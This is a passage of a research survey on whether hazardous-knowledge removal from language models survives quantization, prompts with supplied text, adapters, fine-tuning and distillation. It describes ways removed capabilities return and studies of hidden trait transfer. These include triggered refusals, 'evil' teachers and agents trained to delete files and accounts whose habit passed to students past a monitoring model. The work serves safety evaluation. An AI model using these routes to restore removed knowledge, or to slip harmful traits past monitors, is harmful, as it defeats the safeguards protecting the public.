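A change smaller than the step can still survive if the weight lies near a bucket boundary. For example, a move from 0.31 to 0.32 crosses from bucket 10 to bucket 11 even at 4 bits. If a weight's position in its bucket is random, a change of size δ crosses a boundary with probability δ/Δ, which here is 0.01/0.125, or 8%.

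Unlearning usually makes much smaller changes than this, because developers use low learning rates to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Mishra and Mehreen compared a model before and after gradient ascent with extra training on retained news articles. The average weight had moved by about 0.00003, compared with a 4-bit step of 0.268, and 83% of the weights hadn't moved at all. After quantization to 4 bits, more than 99.9% of the weights were in the same bucket as before unlearning, so the quantized model was almost the original model again.

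However, the share of weights that stay in the same bucket is a poor predictor of how much knowledge returns. That share was already about 99% at 8 bits, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the same unlearning method, on the same news data, kept its effect at that precision. Changes in roughly 1% of the weights seem to have been enough to preserve the unlearning.

Data filtering doesn't have this weakness. An unlearned model's weights are very close to those of an earlier model that has the knowledge, so both can round to the same weights. A filtered model has no earlier version with the knowledge, and rounding errors can't supply facts it never learned. In a small-scale check, the fan-wiki model in the table scored slightly lower at 4 bits. Excision should hold up as well where it deletes the weights that carry the knowledge. But REX follows the deletion with an RMU cleanup, which is ordinary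 unlearning that rounding could in principle undo.

### Attempts at a remedy

Mishra and Mehreen tried to make unlearning survive by forcing larger changes in the model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next word. They added a penalty of

max(0, 0.5 − |z′ − z|)

averaged over the logits, where z is a logit before unlearning and z′ the same logit afterwards. The penalty disappears once the two differ by at least 0.5.

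Their results on the news articles don't support their claim that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits. Without the penalty, quantization raised the score for reproducing the articles from 0 to 24.4, and the score for answering questions about them from 24.3 to 49.5. With the penalty, the 4-bit scores across ten settings ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 for reproducing the articles and from 47.4 to 53.1 for answering questions. The original model scored 36.2 and 54.4 at 4 bits, so most of the knowledge still came back. One likely reason is that many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit, so the penalty doesn't force any single weight across a quantization boundary.

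Zhang and colleagues had more success with SURE, which raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the network that respond most strongly to the unwanted text. When added to gradient ascent with the drift penalty, it lowered the 4-bit Harry Potter score from 75.6 to 16.4. The larger updates can also do more damage. Adding SURE to gradient ascent with extra training lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

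Newer methods do better but don't fully solve the problem. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that widens the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to 8.0% compared with SURE. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) showed no recovery on the Harry Potter novels at 4 bits, but its question-answering score on the news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8.

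### A smaller effect on hazardous knowledge

The 83% figure comes from news and novels, and the effect looks much smaller on WMDP. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applied six existing unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, then tested the resulting models on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions before and after 4-bit quantization. In 34 of the 36 comparisons, the score changed by between −2.7 and +5.7 percentage points. The two exceptions were both for Qwen on cybersecurity, where scores rose by 11.0 and 13.3 points, the larger rise starting from 27.0%.

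Sadhu and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that forgotten knowledge returns under compression. The average weight changes from unlearning were 47 to 828 times smaller than the quantization step. If quantization had erased these changes, the quantized models should have scored nearly as high as the originals. But quantization raised Llama's biology score after gradient ascent only from 26.0% to 31.0%, compared with 76.3% before unlearning.

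The crossing probability may explain part of this. A change of size δ crosses a rounding boundary with probability δ/Δ, and the stored weight then jumps by Δ, so the average change is still δ. Over billions of weights, rounding would add noise to the update without cancelling it, and some updates may be less sensitive to that noise than others. Several of the unlearned models were also badly damaged. Llama's MMLU score fell from 60.3% to 23.5% after gradient ascent, so its low biology score was partly due to a general loss of ability.

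Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, changes only the layers that matter most for the hazardous answers, then enlarges each change to at least the size of the quantization step. After MANSU, Llama scored 43.0% on biology at full precision and 39.0% at 4 bits, and its MMLU score fell by only three points. The removal survived quantization but was far from complete.

A verifier therefore can't predict from the method alone whether a 4-bit version will pass. It has to quantize the model and run the test again, which takes no training and little time. The result matters most for a downloadable model, since many users will quantize it to fit their hardware.

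### Knowledge supplied at run time

A language model can pick up new information or a new task from its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that this ability limits every kind of removal, because it can be used to give a model knowledge that it lost or never had. The paper calls this use of in-context learning "ununlearning".

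Their argument separates basic facts, which they call axioms, from concepts built out of them, which they call theorems. In their example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model must keep "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras, so a user can restore the concept by defining it in one sentence. Similarly, a model with enough knowledge of chemistry might work out a recipe for a bomb from a description of the substance, even if the word "bomb" never appeared in its training data.

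The argument assumes perfect removal, so better unlearning doesn't answer it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They offer no experiments, though, and how far a real model could get from permitted chemistry to a working weapon is an empirical question.

*Deep Ignorance* tested a simpler version, in which the prompt contains the missing fact itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. Each model then answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

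The filtered models did well once they had the abstracts, as did the unfiltered model, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read them in a prompt. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the abstracts contained the answer. Combining the two methods therefore gave some protection against both fine-tuning and supplied abstracts, but no model's protection held when the researchers fine-tuned it on hazardous text and also supplied the abstracts.

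### Missing facts and missing skill

The experiment shows that a prompt can make up for missing facts, but it is weaker evidence about missing skill. Finding an answer in an abstract takes reading comprehension, while someone trying to make a weapon would need help with harder things, such as choosing between conflicting protocols or working out why a step had failed. The filtered models were small and had no instruction training, so they are a poor guide to what a much stronger model could do with the same papers.

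A stronger model would probably need less help. If it has general laboratory knowledge and reasons well, it may need only a few retrieved papers. Search tools make this easier because the user no longer has to find the right text and paste it in.

*Deep Ignorance* raises the objection that a person with a search tool could use it without the model, so the model may add little. This is fair for questions that an abstract answers outright, but weaker when the model combines several sources or explains material the user couldn't follow. To find out how much the model adds, a verifier would have to compare people who have only the search tool with people who have both.

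Developers can also use this weakness deliberately. The researchers suggest that a company serving a filtered model could connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. Everyone would use the same weights, but the capability would depend on access to the database. A verdict on the model without the database would not apply to the version that trusted users get.

### More attempts and added weights

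Increasing inference compute, the computation a model spends while answering, can have a similar effect. If a model answers correctly 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This only helps someone who can recognize the correct answer, perhaps by running code. Longer reasoning might also let a model rebuild a removed concept from facts it kept, as in the tiger example. A test that allows one short answer per question doesn't cover either case.

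LoRA trains small added matrices called adapters, which whoever serves the model can switch off or merge into the main weights. *Deep Ignorance* uses adapters at six layers for its circuit breaking, so switching them off would remove that protection without any training. A company that merges in an adapter from elsewhere also changes the weights, even if it trains nothing itself.

### Writing the configuration into the verdict

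The configuration, C in the earlier form of the claim, therefore has to be specific. "4-bit" is too vague, because different 4-bit formats round weights to different values. A usable entry would name the quantization method, any adapters, the tools and databases the model can use, the maximum prompt length, and the number and length of attempts at each question. A developer that hosts the model can keep these settings fixed, so the verifier can test that one combination. Nobody can fix the settings of a downloadable model, so its verifier should test those that users are likely to choose, including common 4-bit formats and prompts that contain the missing text.

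## Does removal carry over to a model distilled from a cleaned one?

Developers often replace a model with a cheaper one trained on its outputs. If they first unlearn a dangerous capability from the original, the replacement can resist relearning it much better than the original does. This works best when the replacement starts from random weights, and the clearest evidence comes from very small models. When the replacement starts from weights that already encode the knowledge, it can behave as if the capability were gone and still relearn it quickly.

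### How distillation works

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). A language model reads text as tokens, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", a teacher might give "mat" 90% and "sofa" 10%. In ordinary training a model learns only from the word that the document contains. In distillation the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities:

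1. The developer feeds the same text to both models.
2. At each position, the software compares the teacher's probabilities, q, with the student's, p.
3. It adjusts the student's weights to bring p closer to q and leaves the teacher unchanged.

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

For each token v in the vocabulary, the formula takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, then multiplies it by the teacher's probability. The divergence is the sum of these terms, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the student gives "mat" 60% and "sofa" 40%, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

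Developers can also divide both models' logits by a number T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) defines the loss with this temperature and multiplies it by T².

In a simpler form of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it like any other document. People who can reach the teacher only through a chat product usually have to use this method. Each word is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the student needs many samples to learn what it could get at once from the full probabilities. The full probabilities can also pass on more of any hazardous knowledge the teacher still has. The main experiments on removal all use probabilities, so they don't establish how well the method works with sampled text.

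### Identical outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether a model with perfect outputs could still have hidden knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for the dangerous capability. They also trained an oracle, a model of the same design, on the English alone. Unlearning methods are generally designed to imitate such an oracle.

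They then distilled the oracle into two students, using text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students' divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero. They then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point, used the result from whichever worked best for the attacker.

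The student that started out bilingual relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a 300-million-parameter arithmetic model, from which they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

A verifier who tested only behaviour would have passed the formerly bilingual student. More questions wouldn't have helped much, because the student matched the oracle's probabilities for every next token, not just its final answers. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", likewise concludes that output tests alone can't show whether the influence of the unwanted data is gone. To tell the two students apart, a verifier would have to fine-tune both and compare their scores afterwards, or find out which weights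 each one started from.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

Developers don't normally have an oracle, since making one requires training a second model on filtered data. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with an unlearned teacher. For the unlearning, they tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability when it reads unwanted text. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student of the same size, using the original training text.

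That text still included the Korean. This is less risky than it sounds, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than the document's words, and a well-cleaned teacher's probabilities on Korean text contain almost nothing useful. Leaving the Korean in also means that nobody has to sort the training data. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of it.

Every student relearned the removed capability, though more slowly than its teacher did, and some were almost as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. In the LessWrong discussion *distillation robustifies unlearning*, a co-author mentions that even the arithmetic oracle reached 50% on multiplication and division under this attack.

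The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The original model got 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems right and 86.8% of multiplication and division problems. After MaxEnt, it got about 80% and 1.3%. After RMU, it got 62% and 6.8%, so RMU damaged the wanted skill more and removed less of the unwanted one. The student distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the other students, but still much better than its teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how cleanly the teacher separates the two skills. If so, the RMU version of Qwen3.5 described earlier may be a poor teacher, since it still scored 44.1% on WMDP biology.

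Korean and multiplication are also fairly easy to separate from the skills that Lee and colleagues wanted to keep. Knowledge about biological weapons overlaps with ordinary biology, which a useful teacher has to pass on. A student that knows ordinary biology well may need less training to learn the weapons knowledge that was removed from the teacher.

### Is this data filtering by another route?

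In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger questioned whether unlearning and then distilling differs in principle from filtering the data. He argued that RMU makes a model produce noise when text looks harmful and behave as before otherwise. Distilling such a model would amount to filtering the data with a classifier hidden inside the teacher, and a purpose-built classifier might filter more efficiently. A co-author thought small changes in the teacher's predictions on harmless text probably mattered too, but neither had tested this.

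The co-authors' better argument is that a developer can test the unlearned teacher and keep improving it before distilling it, whereas the effects of filtering become clear only after training. Their argument about saving labels is weaker, because a small labelled sample is enough to train a classifier, and the one in *Deep Ignorance* took little compute to run.

Roger also suggested applying unlearning during the original training run, so that the model trains against harmful text instead of skipping it. *DETER* (2026) tests a version of this by filtering the data and also suppressing the unwanted subject during pretraining. At every model size tested, this more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning on the subject, compared with either filtering alone or RMU. These results suggest that a developer can do better than perfect filtering, which Lee and colleagues treat as the gold standard.

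### Damaging and repairing the model

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the developer unlearns the capability, damages a copy of the unlearned model, and then repairs the copy by distilling the undamaged version into it. The damage follows the formula

damaged = (1 − α) · unlearned + α · β · N

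N is random noise of the kind used to initialize new models, and β sets its strength. The mixing coefficient α sets how much of each weight in the unlearned model to discard. At α = 0 the copy is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1 it is a new, randomly initialized model. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise.

The repair stopped when the copy had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills, or after one pass through the training data. Changing α had much more effect than changing β. More damage made relearning slower and repair more expensive. Lee and colleagues measured the gain as

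robustness = (UNDO − unlearning alone) / (filtering − unlearning alone)

where each term is a model's performance after the relearning attack. A value of 0% means that UNDO added nothing, and 100% means that it did as well as perfect filtering. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtering with 60–80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch.

Roger called the weaker settings "brutally expensive" because even 50% robustness took about 30% of the retraining compute, and he had hoped for near-perfect results at 1%. Those percentages may not apply to larger models. Full distillation in these experiments took about as much compute as the original training, which surprised the co-authors too. One of them suggested that keeping the temperature at 1 may have slowed the distillation, and that training the original models only briefly may have made retraining seem to need little compute.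 A developer who already plans to distil a model into a new, randomly initialised student avoids most of the extra compute and has to add only the unlearning.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They used MaxEnt or RMU to unlearn the biology or cybersecurity covered by WMDP, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0. Setting β to zero adds no noise, so the damage step only multiplied every weight by 0.75. They attacked the resulting models with several mixtures of hazardous and ordinary text, in different formats and at different learning rates, and reported the most successful attack.

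UNDO slowed relearning for both methods and both subjects, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Given that loss, UNDO was not clearly better than other methods designed to resist relearning.

Heavier damage wasn't practical because the repaired model lost too much general ability. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After repair, it scored 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at α = 0.35, and 25%, the level of guessing, at α = 0.6. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's original training. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, repair at α = 0.6 had needed about 35% and 20% of the original data, respectively. If Gemma also needed 35%, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used.

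This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it with a longer run on Gemma. The test on hazardous knowledge used a student that kept three-quarters of the value of every weight, while the strong results for students starting from random weights come from tests on Korean and arithmetic.

Model size could also matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that RMU lost robustness with size faster than filtering did. In the largest models, undoing the strictest filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. A randomly initialized student might avoid this problem because it doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, but the study didn't test distillation.

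### Students that start from existing weights

Developers have good reasons not to start from random weights. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes training a randomly initialized model on only the data its developers wanted to retain. The model didn't learn basic language and scored close to 0%. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) notes that students used in practice may already be capable models, such as instruction-tuned open models.

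A student that shares its starting weights with the teacher may also inherit the teacher's behavioural traits from data unrelated to those traits, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of Lee's team cites related findings that the traits don't pass on when the starting weights differ, and argues that starting the student from fresh weights blocks hidden capabilities for a similar reason. The essay adds that heavy damage to the weights seems necessary for robust removal but doesn't guarantee it.

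The closest larger follow-up, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a student with existing weights. The student is Zephyr-7B, which has the hazardous knowledge, and the teacher is a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. In the method, on-policy distillation, the student writes continuations, and training brings its next-token probabilities on that text closer to the teacher's. If the two models split text into tokens differently, the method first groups the tokens so that each comparison covers the same stretch of text. The researchers also trained the student on ordinary conversations to protect its general ability.

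They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on a fill-in version of the WMDP biology questions. General ability is the average score on four tests taken before the fine-tuning.

| Model | Biology before | Biology after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr distilled from the filtered teacher | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |

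After fine-tuning, the distilled student's biology score barely changed, while the RMU model regained about eight points. But the student had started with a higher biology score and was much worse at mathematics, scoring 17.9% on GSM8K before fine-tuning against the RMU model's 32.5%. The distillation material and the test also both came from WMDP, so the removal may be narrower than the scores suggest.

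These results don't contradict the oracle experiment, because Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on the removed subject itself, while Shang and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics. In a related experiment on refusing harmful requests, Shang and colleagues tried a harsher attack, replacing some of the mathematics data with harmful answers. The teacher in that experiment had learned to be safe during pretraining. With no harmful data, the distilled student complied with 21.4% of harmful requests, compared with 38.4% for a model with ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data, the figures were 51.0% and 57.4%. From 20% upwards, the student had no clear advantage, although a model with the teacher's pretraining still complied with only 23.2% of requests at 20%.

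The type of teacher also mattered. When Shang and colleagues used a teacher that had learned safety only after pretraining, its student complied with 15.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with 14.2% for a model with no distillation and 5.2% for the student of the teacher with safety pretraining. This experiment measured refusals, not knowledge, but it is a warning for developers who hope to unlearn a capability from one model and distil the result into another existing model.

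A developer who bases a removal claim about a successor on distillation would need to document the student's starting weights and any training data added afterwards. If those weights already contained the hazardous knowledge, a verifier has little reason to trust the student's raw score more than an ordinary unlearned model's.

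## What comes back when a successor learns from a model that still has the knowledge?

Suppose a developer removes hazardous biology from the web pages it uses to train a new model. An older model, trained before the developer had a filter, then writes some of the new model's training text and grades some of the rest. The new model therefore learns from a model that was trained on many hazardous web pages, even though it was trained on none itself.

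Hazardous knowledge could reach the new model in three ways. The older model could state it in the text it generates, its output probabilities could reveal it, or its text about something else could carry it as a hidden statistical pattern. Researchers have shown that models can repeat their training data, that probabilities can pass on made-up facts in small experiments, and that hidden patterns can pass on preferences and habits. No published study appears to have tested whether a new model trained on filtered data picks up weapons knowledge from an older model trained on unfiltered data.

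### Text that the teacher writes

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. A teacher model that still has hazardous biology knowledge may include some of it in a rewritten textbook chapter or a set of practice questions, and the student model learns it as it would from a web page. The obvious precaution is to run the filter used on web data over the synthetic data as well.

It isn't clear how many developers do this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, lists filters on the pretraining corpus for duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Beam also learned from two teacher models through on-policy distillation, which pretraining filters don't cover.

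Teachers also repeat more of their training data than a simple check would find. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, with only the markers that open a user's turn. They then searched 939,000 examples from one stage of its training for the closest match to what it generated. They measured closeness by edit distance, as Yoon and colleagues did, and with an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers.

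In one case OLMo 2 reproduced a maths question from its training data with the same answer and nearly the same working, but with different incorrect answer choices. The embedding similarity was 0.986, but the edit-distance similarity was 0.699, well below the 0.9 that researchers commonly require to call something a copy. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by characters misses at least nine-tenths of the data that can be extracted this way, and point out that distilling from a model therefore means training partly on its original dataset.

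That result comes from instruction data, not hazardous documents, and a filter that looks for a topic doesn't have to recognize a particular document. Still, it gives reason to be cautious about filters that depend on exact wording. The term search in *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, let through anything with fewer than two key terms. A teacher model's two-sentence answer could easily contain only one, or none if it explains the point in everyday language. A developer would do better to run a small classifier, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, on every synthetic passage.

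### What the teacher's probabilities give away

A developer might remove every hazardous passage from the text it uses for distillation. The student may still pick up the removed facts if it learns from the teacher's full probabilities, often called soft labels.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, isolated this effect with random data. They assigned random labels to inputs and trained a teacher until it had memorized them all. They then trained a student on some of those inputs, using the teacher's probabilities as labels, and tested it on the rest. Because the original labels were random, the student couldn't infer the missing ones from a general rule, so any accuracy above chance had to come from the teacher.

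The simplest case, a linear model with two possible labels, shows how this works. The teacher has d weights, and its logit for each input is a weighted sum of d numbers. Every logit therefore gives the student one equation in d unknowns. If the teacher memorized n facts and the student sees a fraction ρ of them, the student can solve for all the weights once

ρ · n ≥ d, or equivalently n/d ≥ 1/ρ

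The student is then an exact copy of the teacher, including the facts it was not shown. A linear model can memorize only about 2d random labels, which also puts an upper limit on n. Full recovery therefore happens when n/d is between 1/ρ and roughly 2.

In the experiment, d, the number of unknowns, was 1,600. If a teacher has memorized 2,100 facts and a student is trained on 80% of them (1,680), the student has more equations than unknowns, so it also recovers the other 420. With too few facts to determine the weights, the student may still do somewhat better than guessing on those it hasn't seen. If the teacher has too many facts to memorize, it gets some wrong, and the student can't recover those.

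Small neural networks behaved similarly, except that a student could also recover some of the held-out facts by memorizing the soft labels without matching the teacher overall. In one test, Behrens and Zdeborová removed every input of one class from the student's data, which is roughly what a topic filter does. The student could still identify some members of that class, as long as the soft labels for other inputs included the class's probabilities. When they set those probabilities to zero, the student's performance on the class collapsed.

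They also tested GPT-2, an early language model. The teacher memorized 6,000 random number sequences, each assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So a language model can recover hundreds of arbitrary facts that its developer withheld.

Those percentages should not be used to predict results for a commercial model, because the facts were synthetic and all of one form, and the student saw many others of the same form. The teacher and student also had the same design. The temperature was 20, which reveals more about the teacher than Lee and colleagues' temperature of 1 does. In another of Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, at a temperature of 0.1, the student's results no longer depended on the teacher.

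Newer experiments with larger language models also found that a teacher's probabilities transfer more to a student than its text does. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as a particular combination of common words. They then distilled the teachers using 3,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of the trained refusal. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused at most 3% of triggered requests, while students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same questions refused up to 85.5%.

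One possible defence is to pass on only the teacher's most likely tokens. Behrens and Zdeborová suspected that this might block memorized facts, because discarding the smallest probabilities hurt their students' recall. But when Mansurov and colleagues passed on only the top 1,000 tokens at each position, the student still learned the trained refusal. A developer who wants to limit this transfer would need to pass on far fewer tokens, or have the teacher write text and filter it.

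### Text that never mentions the subject

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the standard experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
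3. They throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce, because a network's internal links between concepts overlap. A student with the same starting weights has the same links, so shifting towards cats is one way for it to reproduce the numbers. In a different model, the same shift in numbers may correspond to something else or to nothing. This plausibly explains why the effect is most reliable when teacher and student derive from the same base model, though researchers haven't settled the mechanism.

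Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that such data does contain enough information to identify the instruction, at least in theory. Let s* be the instruction the teacher received and s any other. The average loss when the base model tries to predict the teacher's replies to a question x under instruction s is

loss(s) = constant + D(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))

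where D is the KL divergence from the previous section, averaged over the questions. It is zero when s is the original instruction, and under mild conditions no other instruction makes it zero. Someone with the same base model could therefore recover the instruction by searching for the text that best predicts the numbers.

SALVE is a search method that does this approximately. It first learns a string of artificial tokens that predicts the data well, then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and keeps the wording that fits best. SALVE identified the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven existing search methods never identified it, including one that used a language model to propose instructions, and an eighth identified it in seven runs.

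SALVE lets developers check synthetic data for hidden traits before training on it. It's less promising as a check for hazardous knowledge, because it looks for a short instruction that explains the data. A teacher model's knowledge of pathogens comes from training on thousands of documents, which no short instruction could replace.

### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

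W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where B and A are the small added matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. They varied r and found that the effect was weak at low ranks, peaked in the middle, and faded again at high ranks. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

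The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, a student answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time before training. After training with Qwen's standard prompt, it answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% with no prompt. A verifier who tested this student without a system prompt would have seen almost no effect.

If they are right, a developer who trains a successor from scratch has little reason to worry about hidden patterns, because training from scratch updates every weight. Customers who fine-tune with LoRA would have more reason to worry. But there are at least two reasons to doubt that LoRA fully explains the effect. Cloud and colleagues found their strongest effects in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses. Hu and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA, in models that had previously shown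 none, by training only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into numbers. SALVE could also name the trait in data that had not influenced a student, so the data contained information that the student's training had failed to pick up.

More data makes the effect stronger and more specific. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave teachers a favourite animal and trained students on varying numbers of number lists the teachers had generated. Students' preference for the teacher's animal rose more than their preference for any other animal in 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 with 40,000. A student whose teacher favoured tigers might favour lions at first and shift to tigers as the data grew.

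In the same study, a teacher instructed to be evil wrote only numbers, yet its students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for students of an ordinary teacher. Some traits also passed between model families. When a Qwen teacher was instructed to identify as GPT, a student based on Google's Gemma ranked GPT as its most likely identity after 100,000 examples. Using a different base model for the student therefore weakens the effect but doesn't reliably stop it.

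These students were all trained with LoRA, so the results don't address Nief and colleagues' main claim. They do undermine the common shortcut of checking a small pilot dataset and then training on a much larger one.

Testing only for the teacher's own trait can also miss a transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tried 30 traits at a time and measured how much each answer gained. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald raised the student's preference for green more than for emerald. If knowledge behaved like this, which nobody has shown, a verifier would need to test the successor on subjects close to the one in the removal claim.

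### Exam performance and unsafe habits

A liking for wolves is very different from knowledge of virology. In the experiment closest to hazardous knowledge, Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models on science exams and had them write lists of numbers. Student models trained on these lists then did better on the same exams.

The results on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, are weaker than they look. Average scores rose from 26.25% to 29.42%, where guessing would score about 25%. In a control on the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, lists from a teacher that had never trained on the exam raised the score from 26.26% to 28.28%, and lists from the exam-trained teacher raised it to 29.80%. This version of the test has 198 questions, so the difference between the two teachers is three questions.

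The evidence is stronger on ARC-Challenge, a school science exam. The same small student scored 50.00% at the start, 47.44% after training on lists from the ordinary teacher, and 56.31% after training on lists from the exam-trained one. This student and its teacher were different sizes, so they can't have started with identical weights. Most experiments used a single training run, though, and the Gemma students' ARC scores barely moved, perhaps because they were already high.

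What the teacher had learned also matters. For GPQA, the teacher had trained on the test questions themselves, so the student could have picked up specific answers, but its gain was tiny. For ARC, the teacher had trained on separate questions, so the student's larger gain may reflect a better way of handling such exams rather than new knowledge of science. Dong and colleagues' result on mathematics can be read similarly. A teacher trained on school maths problems improved its students through number lists alone, and the students also improved on a harder maths test.

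Unsafe habits can pass between AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts whenever it could. They had it write 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete" or "wipe", and trained student models on the rest. Then they gave the students 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had logged in at odd times.

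The students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for the original model. But the three training runs gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%, so the average is a rough guide at best. Part of the rise was also unrelated to deletion. Students of a teacher trained on the same tasks, but with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time, apparently because they learned from the training format to act at once instead of investigating first.

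In a follow-up, the tools worked and the agents could investigate before acting. Students of the deletion-trained teacher destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control group and 6.4% for the original model. A language model that checked the plans for hints of deletion found one suspicious plan in 1,200, and removing it didn't help.

Dang and colleagues couldn't find what carried the habit. One candidate is the filter, which discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion-trained teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers'. The selection of tasks that survived may therefore have revealed something about the teacher, even though each plan looked harmless. This can't be the full explanation, because the habit also passed in larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

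A teacher model can pass on a trait by selecting examples, even if it writes none of them. Hu and colleagues examined data from a method in which a model with a hidden instruction only ranks existing examples, and SALVE recovered the instruction from the examples selected. Using an unfiltered model as a grader may therefore not be safe, although a grade probably reveals far less than a full set of probabilities.

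### Would weapons knowledge pass this way?

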